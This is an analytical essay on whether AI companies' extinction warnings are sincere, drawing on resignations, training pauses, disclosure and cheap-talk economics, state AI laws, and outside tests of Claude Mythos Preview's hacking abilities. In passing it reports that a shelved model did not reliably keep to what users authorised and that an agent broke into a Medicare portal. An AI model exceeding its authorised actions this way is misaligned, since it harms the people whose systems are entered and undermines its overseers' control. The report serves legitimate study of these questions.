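Opinion polls give some support to Alexander's argument that the plots would be bad business. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes polling by David Shor in which 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action. A company hoping for light regulation would hardly want to encourage these views.

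The warnings don't seem to have driven many customers away, though. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% of whom thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. If people can fear a product and keep paying for it, frightening them is less foolish than Alexander thinks, and companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies anyway.

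### Resignations and lost equity

People can issue warnings they don't believe, so it helps to look at what they have given up. A *costly action* is a step that loses someone money or time and would be unattractive if their stated belief were false. An assessor can ask how probable such an action would be if the warnings were sincere, and how probable it would be if they were strategic, meaning that the speakers found them useful but didn't believe them. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio well above 1 favours sincerity, and a ratio near 1 means the action is almost no evidence either way.

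Resignations are the clearest evidence that the warnings are sincere. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Robert O'Callahan, whose team at Google was designing faster and cheaper AI chips, quit because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

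People who leave after a quarrel or for a better job sometimes give a nobler reason, but someone with millions at stake could usually wait for the money before leaving. If one worried researcher in 50 would give up the money, and one unworried researcher in 1,000 would do so while pretending to be worried, the likelihood ratio in favor of sincerity is 20.

That ratio applies to Coxon, the person who resigned. He said that neither of his employers was acting responsibly, so his departure doesn't suggest that he trusted their leaders. It does show that sincere fear exists inside the companies, and a purely cynical marketing campaign there would need many people to keep quiet.

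Mowshowitz argues that if the companies wanted to spread the idea of extinction, they would not discourage their employees from discussing it. He cites interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, in which former employees outnumber current ones. He says current staff face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. This counts against the theory that any talk of doom is good for business. But a company might still welcome a warning from its chief executive, who can add that the company is handling the danger, but not one from an employee who thinks it isn't.

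Many people who worry about AI risk still work at AI labs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. In the same series of interviews, his colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

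Critics sometimes treat staying at an AI company as proof of bad faith. Alexander thinks worried employees don't have to quit, and that campaigns urging them to could make things worse if other companies carried on. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, where he writes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. But sincere and cynical people would both often stay in a well-paid job, so staying is very weak evidence of whether someone is sincere.

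### Pauses, a shelved model and a dropped pledge

Companies have also taken costly steps. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after further incidents, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised.

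These delays set OpenAI back in its competition with Anthropic and Google, but they would also make sense for a company that cared only about lawsuits, since state attorneys general were already investigating it. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came from *The Wall Street Journal*, so it wasn't much of a publicity stunt, but any seller might hold back a model that exceeds its instructions, because it is a faulty product. OpenAI's private statements are consistent with its public ones. Altman told staff in September that he was open to slowing the company down, according to a Bloomberg article summarised by the Greek site Insider.gr, though he must have known that his remarks could leak.

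However, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A sincere company could reason that pausing alone would only put a less careful competitor in front. But Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and could stop on their own, according to Smartmania. A company that never meant its promise would also be likely to abandon it once keeping it became expensive.

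The probabilities below are rough guesses that show how the reasoning works.

| Action | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

An assessor who began with a 50% estimate that OpenAI was sincere would reach 67% after the pauses. Adding the shelved model would raise this to 75% if the decisions were independent, but the same run of incidents probably influenced both. For Anthropic, the dropped pledge alone would lower a 50% estimate to 33%. Amodei's record since 2013 probably outweighs this, because few people would adopt a concern about superintelligence as a sales technique years before they had a product.

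### When a sincere belief is also convenient

Even some critics of the companies accept that the fear is sincere. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, said that many of these views are "very genuinely held". But he also thinks American companies are vulnerable to cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Stricter rules on such models would benefit the American companies commercially. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a much more hostile article, also grants that most of the people giving warnings are sincere, but accuses them of wanting to decide who may build AI.

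Sincere people can still deceive themselves. A researcher might believe that superhuman AI is dangerous and that somebody will build it soon. She may conclude that careful people should build it first, and that she and her friends are careful people. She could be honest at every step, yet the conclusion lets her keep a fascinating job and become rich. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of AI safety research, argues that a practical approach to safety helped the three leading companies push towards human-level AI "under the banner of safety".

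A belief can be convenient for a company and still be true, but the convenient part deserves extra scrutiny. Here that part is usually the claim that the danger is manageable if this particular company manages it. An assessor could accept a company's warning about what its models can do and still doubt its claim that it should be the one to build them.

### Who joins these companies?

In *The Flood*, Leicht describes employees at the leading AI developers as a "highly idiosyncratic crowd deeply convinced of the singular importance of AI". If people who already fear AI prefer to work where they think they can make it safer, then the staff agree about the risks partly because of who joins these companies and partly because of the evidence.

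Suppose 10% of AI researchers are very worried about extinction and are five times as likely as others to join a company that talks about it. They would make up about 36% of its researchers before any of them had seen a confidential result. An outsider who noticed how many were worried might wrongly conclude that the company's secret models had worried them.

Audiences for discussions of AI risk select themselves in a similar way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, attendees put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an average of 16.2% on a similar question. Changes to the wording and two years of progress in AI may explain part of the gap, but people who come to hear about catastrophe are clearly not typical. The people Palisade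 interviewed are not typical either, since the organisation found them through its own contacts and safety staff are over-represented.

The bias can also go the other way, because researchers who think AI is too dangerous to build may refuse to join an AI company or may leave the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

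An employee who joined unworried and became alarmed by internal results should count as stronger evidence than one who was already alarmed on joining.

### How independent are the outside experts?

Researchers outside the companies read system cards and incident reports too. If a panel counts OpenAI's account of a break-in as evidence and then counts the alarm of 100 researchers who read it, the panel has partly counted the same evidence twice.

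The fear is older than the companies. In 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI was founded in 2015, Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts, partly in response to a concern about superintelligent AI that already existed "in some quarters". The median respondent expected an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

The companies have since had more influence. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2061. That date moved only to 2059 in the 2022 survey, but to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Researchers could try ChatGPT themselves, so they didn't have to rely on OpenAI's claims about what it could do. They can't check a company's claims about an unreleased model or an internal incident in the same way.

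More recent opinions probably depend more on such disclosures. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. They answered within weeks of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Nobody has measured how much those events affected the answers.

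Alexander's best-known independent experts are not completely independent either. One is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely. Leaving his job is a good sign that he meant his warning, but he had formed his views partly from inside a company. Bengio had no such job, but he now leads international reviews that draw on company disclosures, so his current opinion is less independent of them than his first warnings were.

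### Sincerity and accuracy

A person can sincerely believe a claim about AI risk that is false. Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about half, while LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%. Both may be sincere, but they can't both be right, and an assessor can't tell who is right from how strongly each believes his own estimate.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, complains that predictions of extinction are often too vague to disprove. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a superintelligent system tricking a person into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that a virus needs the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one misplaced part can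 ruin it. An assessor can test this disagreement by checking how much a model helps with each step, without knowing anyone's motives. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two sceptics, also recommends examining how a catastrophe would come about.

Evidence that a warning is sincere makes a deliberate lie less likely, but it doesn't rule out a weak test, a poor inference or the effect of years of talking mainly to people who agree. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes the companies are gambling with people's lives. Whether they are depends on what their models can do, how the models behave and how well the safeguards work, and he would have resigned even if he had misjudged all of these.

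## Whether opposing incentives cancel out: what the theory of disclosure predicts

Even a sincere company has to decide what to publish, and it faces pressure both to make risk look larger and to make it look smaller. Investors may pay more for a powerful model, while regulators may restrict it. Economists have studied similar problems for almost fifty years, mostly with companies that know more about their own profits or products than investors and customers do. In their models, opposing pressures can make a company honest, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

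What disclosure theory predicts depends largely on whether outsiders can check a company's statements. A company can hide a checkable test record but can't fake it, whereas it can say its model is powerful whether or not that is true.

### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose a company has tested a model, and everyone knows that it has. The model's danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the test measures it exactly. The company wants to look safe. It can publish the result or withhold it, but it can't publish a false one.

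If such companies always stayed silent, readers would put the danger at 0.5. Every company with a result below 0.5 would then look safer by publishing. Once those companies publish, readers know that a silent company's result is above 0.5, so they raise their estimate for silent companies to 0.75. Companies between 0.5 and 0.75 now look safer by publishing, which pushes the estimate up to 0.875. This continues until every company except the most dangerous has published. If companies wanted to look powerful instead, all but the weakest would publish, for the same reason.

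Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Economists call the process *unravelling*, and in theory it lets readers learn everything even if no law forces companies to disclose it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) uses the theory to examine what laws and regulations can add when sellers choose which verifiable information to give buyers.

Unravelling only works if readers know that the company has information it could disclose. Experts who read a system card expect to see biology tests, so they would notice if the company left them out. But hardly any people outside OpenAI could have inferred anything from its silence about the Medicare portal, because few of them knew that an agent had broken in.

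### When the company may have no result

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early if a company might have no evidence. A company with a bad result can then keep quiet and pass for one that never ran the test.

Suppose that only half of all companies have a test result, and that the other half can't prove they have none. Companies again want to look safe, and readers know this. A company publishes if its result is below some threshold *t* and otherwise stays silent. A reader who sees silence has to consider two possibilities:

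- The company has no result. This describes half of all companies, and their average danger is 0.5.
- The company is hiding a result above *t*. This describes 0.5 × (1 − *t*) of all companies, and their average danger is (1 + *t*)/2.

The reader's estimate for a silent company is the weighted average:

[0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *t*)] = (2 − *t*²) / (4 − 2*t*)

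A company whose result is exactly *t* must look equally dangerous whether it publishes or not, because otherwise the threshold would move. Setting the estimate equal to *t* gives *t*² − 4*t* + 2 = 0, so *t* = 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

The published results therefore run from 0 to 0.586. A reader who simply averages them gets 0.293, well below the true average of 0.5, even though every published result is accurate.

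If the companies want to look powerful, they publish only results above a threshold *s*. The same steps give *s*² + 2*s* − 1 = 0, so *s* is about 0.414. A reader who averages the published results gets 0.707, which is too high by the same amount. A general equation in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives the same threshold.

A reader who accounts for companies' silence neither overestimates nor underestimates risk on average. When companies want to look safe, about 29.3% of them publish, and their results average 0.293. The reader estimates an average of 0.586 for the other 70.7%. The overall estimate is therefore 0.293 × 0.293 + 0.707 × 0.586 = 0.5, which equals the true average.

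The reader is still wrong about many individual companies. About 71% of the companies that disclose nothing have no result to disclose, and their average danger is 0.5. The rest are hiding results that average 0.793. Because the reader can't tell the two groups apart, the reader overestimates the danger of the first and greatly underestimates the danger of the second.

The problem shrinks slowly as companies become more likely to have a result. If 90% of companies have one, those that want to look safe still hide any result above 0.76. At 99%, they hide those above 0.91.

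### Making silence easier to read

An authority can remove some of this doubt by requesting a test in advance. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) models a decision-maker who depends on a biased agent for evidence. If she hasn't requested a test, she can't tell whether the agent has no evidence or is withholding it. The agent may then run a test anyway and report only a favourable result. For some testing costs, her best policy is to request more evidence when the earlier report favoured the agent.

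Their main example is the American system for allocating donated livers, in which sicker patients get priority. Transplant centres must update patients' test results by fixed deadlines but may do so earlier. Records show that centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority and tended to wait until the deadline to report changes that lowered it. An AI company that can choose when to disclose an incident has a similar opportunity.

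Public deadlines can make delay informative too. *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (Buhai, 2025) studies a sealed record, such as an internal audit file, when everyone knows that it exists, who holds it and when the holder reviews it. If the holder keeps the record sealed at a review, outsiders can rule out any contents that would have led to its release. Without known review dates, they can't tell whether the holder has decided to withhold the record or hasn't looked at it yet. Outsiders had no such dates for any of the 2026 incidents.

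### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

In practice, people often don't draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders had accurate beliefs, on average, about how receivers would act.

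Suppose readers in the worked example treat silence as uninformative and put every silent company at 0.5. Companies that want to look safe then publish only results below 0.5. A quarter of all companies publish, with an average result of 0.25, so readers' overall estimate is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4375. That is too low, but much closer to the truth than the 0.293 they would get by ignoring silent companies.

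A UN panel has more time and expertise than players in a laboratory game, so it may do better. But it rarely gets the feedback that the players needed, because nobody later tells assessors how dangerous a model actually was.

### When readers don't know what the company wants

The reader in the worked example can correct for silence only because she knows that companies want to look safe. Critics of AI companies disagree about whether these companies do.

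Suppose half the companies want to look safe, the other half want to look powerful, and readers can't tell which is which. Silence could then hide a high result or a low one, so 0.5 is a sensible estimate of any silent company's result. Companies that want to look safe publish results below 0.5, and those that want to look powerful publish results above it.

The two biases cancel across all companies, so the average estimate is correct. But the average estimate is 0.4375 for companies that want to look safe and 0.5625 for those that want to look powerful. A careful reader therefore makes the same error about each group as a naive reader.

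Unravelling also fails here even if everyone knows that every company has a result. If one company hides a 0.9 and another hides a 0.1, readers estimate 0.5 for both, and each company prefers that to the truth. Readers can't raise or lower their estimate to punish one company without rewarding the other.

Opposing incentives can cancel out in an average over many companies and still leave most individual estimates wrong. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and a public body usually wants to know about a particular model, so a correct average doesn't help much.

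### When publishing has a cost

Companies also withhold results because publishing them can do harm. The details of a biology test might help a competitor or a criminal. Suppose every company has a result and wants to look safe, but publishing harms it as much as looking 0.1 more dangerous would. Companies then withhold results above 0.8. Readers estimate the danger of silent companies at 0.9, so a company with a result of 0.8 would look 0.1 safer by publishing, which would only offset the harm.

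Bertomeu and colleagues combine this idea with Dye's. They treat the cost of publishing as a random amount that only the company knows. Dye's model is then the special case in which the cost is either zero or too high for the company to publish. The cost can also be negative, for instance if the company faces a penalty for silence, and the company may then publish bad news.

In a version of the model with normally distributed disclosure costs, greater uncertainty about the cost makes disclosure less likely, provided the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large. If outsiders can't tell what an admission would cost a company, its silence could have a wider range of innocent explanations.

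Bertomeu and colleagues tested the model on 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose whether to forecast their own earnings. The average forecast was 0.21 standard deviations above what analysts expected, so companies leaned towards good news. But they also published many bad forecasts, which a fixed threshold can't explain. The estimates imply that a company whose earnings turned out one standard deviation above expectations had about a 38% chance of having published a forecast, compared with about 30% for a company one standard deviation below.

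This bias is much weaker than the one in the worked example. A company that publishes bad news may therefore not always do so, since it may have had an unusually good reason this time. The study would be hard to repeat for AI because there is no later figure for a model's danger comparable to reported earnings. Companies eventually report their earnings whether or not they made a forecast, which allowed Bertomeu and colleagues to estimate what the silent ones had held back.

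Companies may also publish to avoid stricter rules. In the model in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019), companies facing such a threat mostly disclose just enough to deter regulation. Deterrence often requires some companies to disclose more than others, so each is tempted to leave the extra disclosure to its competitors. An increase in voluntary safety reporting may therefore reflect the threat of regulation more than any change in the danger.

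### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. A chief executive's prediction about next year's model is close to this. If a speaker always wants the audience to believe the same thing, whatever the truth, the audience has no reason to listen.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the audience want roughly the same thing, though the speaker has to be vague. Suppose a company sincerely thinks the public is complacent, so it wants readers' estimates of danger to be 0.1 above the truth. If readers believed its exact figures, it would add 0.1 to each. Readers would start subtracting 0.1, and the company would then have to add more.

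In a standard version of the model, the company can credibly say no more than whether the danger is above or below 0.3. Readers who hear "low" estimate 0.15, and readers who hear "high" estimate 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants readers to estimate 0.4, and both estimates miss that by 0.25, so it has no preference. Companies below 0.3 prefer to say "low", and companies above it prefer "high". If the company wanted to raise estimates by 0.25 or more, it couldn't credibly say anything.

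### One statement for investors and regulators

AI companies speak to investors and regulators at once, which can make cheap talk more believable. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a speaker who knows which of two situations is true and talks to two audiences, either separately or together.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Some companies have a strong model and others have a weak one. If investors think a company's model is strong, the company gains 10 if they are right and 3 if they are wrong, perhaps because investors soon notice when a product disappoints. If regulators think the model is strong, the company loses 6 whether or not they are right. If both audiences think the model is weak, the company gets 0.

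In private meetings, both the strong company and the weak one would tell investors they are powerful and tell regulators they are weak. The weak company would be lying to investors and the strong one to regulators, so neither audience can learn anything from what it hears in private.

Now suppose each company can make only one public statement. The strong company gets 10 − 6 = 4 by claiming power, so it tells the truth. The weak company would get 3 − 6 = −3 by claiming power, so it admits it is weak. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*, because each audience keeps the company honest with the other.

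It stops working if one audience matters too much:

| Cost of regulation | Strong company's gain from claiming power | Weak company's gain from claiming power | Public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | Both claim power, so the weak company overclaims |
| 6 | 4 | −3 | Both tell the truth |
| 12 | −2 | −9 | Both claim weakness, so the strong company underclaims |

With these payoffs, public statements are truthful when regulation costs between 3 and 10. Outside that range, both companies say the same thing. A credulous reader then overestimates the weak company or underestimates the strong one, while a sceptical reader ignores the statements and keeps her earlier belief.

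The example assumes that both audiences know the payoffs, that they react independently, and that a company found to have lied suffers no penalty or loss of reputation. But real investors care what regulators will do. It is also uncertain how much investors reward a frightening model, so nobody can say where the AI industry falls in the table.

### When opposing pressures don't produce honesty

Opposing pressures are not enough to make companies tell the truth. If the weak company also gained 10 from impressing investors, both companies would claim to be strong when regulation cost less than 10, and both would claim to be weak when it cost more. Both tell the truth only if claiming to be strong benefits a strong company but not a weak one.

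Regulation could easily have the opposite effect. Regulators who inspect models might impose heavy duties on a strong one and soon leave a weak one alone. Suppose that being thought powerful costs the strong company 12 and the weak company 2. On balance, the strong company would then lose 2 by claiming power and the weak one would gain 1. If readers believed both companies, the strong one would understate its model's power and the weak one would overstate it. A panel that took both statements at face value might estimate the average danger correctly but misjudge which model was more dangerous.

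Investors and regulators both like to hear that a model is well protected, so a company can please both by exaggerating how well its safeguards work. The theory therefore gives less reason to trust public claims about safeguards than public claims about capability.

Exaggerating safeguards can also make a company's capability claims less reliable. If a company persuades regulators that its filters work, being thought powerful might reduce its payoff by 1 instead of 6. The weak company would then gain 3 − 1 = 2 by claiming to be powerful, so it would exaggerate both its model's capabilities and its safeguards.

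### When a public statement is less honest than a private one

A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. Their examples include letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less frank if the candidate will read them. An AI company might privately tell a government institute about a weakness in its filter because the institute could help fix it. If that help were worth 2 to the company and publicity would cost it 5 in lost customers, it would admit the weakness in private but deny it in public.

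In the two-situation model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) finds cases with three situations where even this fails, and the speaker can communicate credibly in private but not in public.

Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, applied similar reasoning to a company that needs a fixed sum from investors and faces a competitor. The company wants investors to expect high demand, so that it can sell them a smaller share of itself, but it wants the competitor to expect low demand and produce less. Raghunandan (2015), in slides titled *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, explains why neither audience would believe a private claim. A public claim can be believable, but it can only give a range for demand.

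Even this limited honesty is possible only if the company needs a moderate amount of money relative to its value. If it needs a lot, it cares mainly about impressing investors and its claims become uninformative, while if it needs very little, it cares mainly about misleading the competitor. This suggests that a company's claims could become less reliable when it has to sell a large part of itself, even if its model and beliefs haven't changed.

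Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that players communicated more information in games where the theory allowed truthful statements than in games where it predicted uninformative ones. Adding another audience also changed how the sender and receiver communicated. However, the payoffs in these games were known, while outsiders have to guess the payoffs for AI companies.

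### Laws that let people compare the statements

Companies can escape mutual discipline by telling each audience something different. In the worked example, a strong company that tells investors it is strong and regulators it is weak gets 10 instead of 4. A weak company that does the same gets 3 instead of 0. To deter both, the expected penalty for inconsistency must be more than 6, so if the chance of getting caught is 10%, the penalty itself must be more than 60.

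New American state laws could raise that chance. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, warn companies in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that plaintiffs and regulators can compare the records these laws require with what a company tells investors and customers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and a transparency report, which can be a system card. They must also give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements in these submissions. If a developer boasted to investors about a model's hacking ability but played it down in a confidential summary, its statements to investors would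 be evidence against it.

Connecticut's S.B. 5 requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of staff reports about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company reassures investors while its staff are warning of a disaster, and a disaster then makes the share price fall. Investors could use the summaries to argue that the company knew its reassurances were false.

A lawsuit over a driverless car suggests how such a comparison might work. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The company also had to describe the accident to regulators, and the full story became public only after California suspended its permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed after comparing Cruise's public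 statements with the regulatory record. The court had not yet decided whether Cruise committed fraud.

These laws probably can't make private statements have the same effect as public ones. Confidential reports stay confidential unless a lawsuit, a leak or an investigation reveals them. And if a company makes the same error in every document, there is no inconsistency to find.

Companies can also protect themselves by saying less. In the Cruise case, the court allowed claims about the phrase "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but not about "fully driverless". Courts often treat general statements about safety as harmless promotion. Pao and colleagues therefore recommend plain, non-technical language in public statements as safer. A company that follows this advice will contradict itself less often, but its public statements will also give an assessor less to test.

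## What outside checks of company claims have found

An *outside check* is a test of a company's claim by a party that the company neither owns nor directs. Such a test can show fairly quickly whether a model does what the company says, even if people go on arguing about the company's motives for years. Few claims have attracted as many tests as Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Sam Altman accused the company of promoting through fear.

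### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it to the public. It instead gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before other companies built similar models.

The dispute is about two abilities, finding a *vulnerability* (a flaw in software that an attacker could use) and writing an *exploit* (a working attack that uses the flaw). In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that Mythos Preview could do both in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They said that it had found thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit overnight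 and had a working one the next morning.

Their most striking comparison used flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Carlini and colleagues also reported that, in several thousand scans, Mythos Preview never broke into a Linux machine from another machine, although it could take full control of one where it already had an ordinary user's account. They wrote that publicly available models were already "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities".

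Outsiders could check little of this at first because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of the reports it was holding back. Once it releases a report, anyone can check it against its fingerprint, and a match proves that Anthropic already had the document in April. Until then, outsiders can't verify what the files contain, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the files could be empty.

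In the argument that followed, people often treated three claims as one: that the ability is real, that only Mythos Preview has it, and that it works against well-defended targets.

### Is the ability real?

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network for models to attack. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 runs, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

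In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same network in 6 of 10 runs. The higher count could be luck, since two versions that each had a 45% chance of finishing a run would differ by three or more runs in about 26% of such comparisons. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since April, so the institute's first report apparently described a weaker model than the one already in use.

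Mozilla, a Glasswing partner, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it attributed to Mythos Preview, though Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the official security notice credited Claude with only three numbered entries. The two counts may not conflict, because a notice can group many bugs under one number. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits "other AI models" and says that only a few months earlier, open-source developers mostly regarded AI-written bug reports as worthless.

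Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It found one minor vulnerability in the code and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI notes that curl is one of the most heavily audited programs and that other AI tools had already scanned it, so there was probably little left to find. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools.

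The ability is real. Institute staff watched the model use it on networks they had built themselves, and Mozilla had to fix the flaws in its code.

### How many false alarms?

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, security researcher Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that its expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier and Lie replied that this left out how often the model had flagged sound code. A model that finds 100 real flaws saves its users a lot of work if it also raises 10 false alarms, but could leave them worse off if it raises 10,000.

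Anthropic partly answered the objection in May. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities, so the false-alarm rate was low, but they confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. The other 37.6% were either false or less serious than the model had rated them. The April figure of 89% had suggested more reliable ratings, though the two samples may not be comparable.

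The rate that Schneier and Lie asked about is still missing. In April, a second copy of Mythos Preview screened each report before a person saw it. If Anthropic was still doing this in May, the 9.4% applies only to reports that passed the screening. For most users, a rate measured after screening is more useful, because automatic screening takes them little time. Most of the reviewers came from six independent security firms, but Anthropic chose and hired them, so their review isn't quite an outside check.

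A June follow-up, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), objects that software makers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the details. By Anthropic's count, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, or 14%. This low figure is only weak evidence that the flaws aren't real, because volunteers maintain much of the software and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier's complaint about the missing details is stronger, because the people who could confirm most of the findings must keep quiet until a fix is ready.

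### The 181 Firefox exploits

The Firefox figure is less impressive than it sounds. *Firefox 147*, part of an unofficial online copy of Anthropic's system card, describes the test. The model got five attempts at each of 50 types of crash, or 250 in total, and succeeded in 181 of them (72.4%). Almost all of the successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws and ran the test again, the share of full exploits fell to 4.4%, or about 11 in 250.

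The model's 181 successful attacks on Firefox therefore mostly used the same two methods. With those two excluded, it still got at least part of the way to an exploit in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

Anthropic ran the second test itself and published the result, so critics who cite the fall to 4.4% are relying on the company's own disclosure. The passage in the announcement that gives the 181 figure doesn't mention that result, though a footnote there says the test left out the browser's *sandbox*, a barrier meant to contain an attack that gets through.

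Schneier and Lie overstated Anthropic's claim about Mythos. They wrote that Mythos had found the Firefox flaws and turned them into "181 usable attacks". But Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed them. 181 was the number of successful attempts, not of different attacks.

### Can other models do the same?

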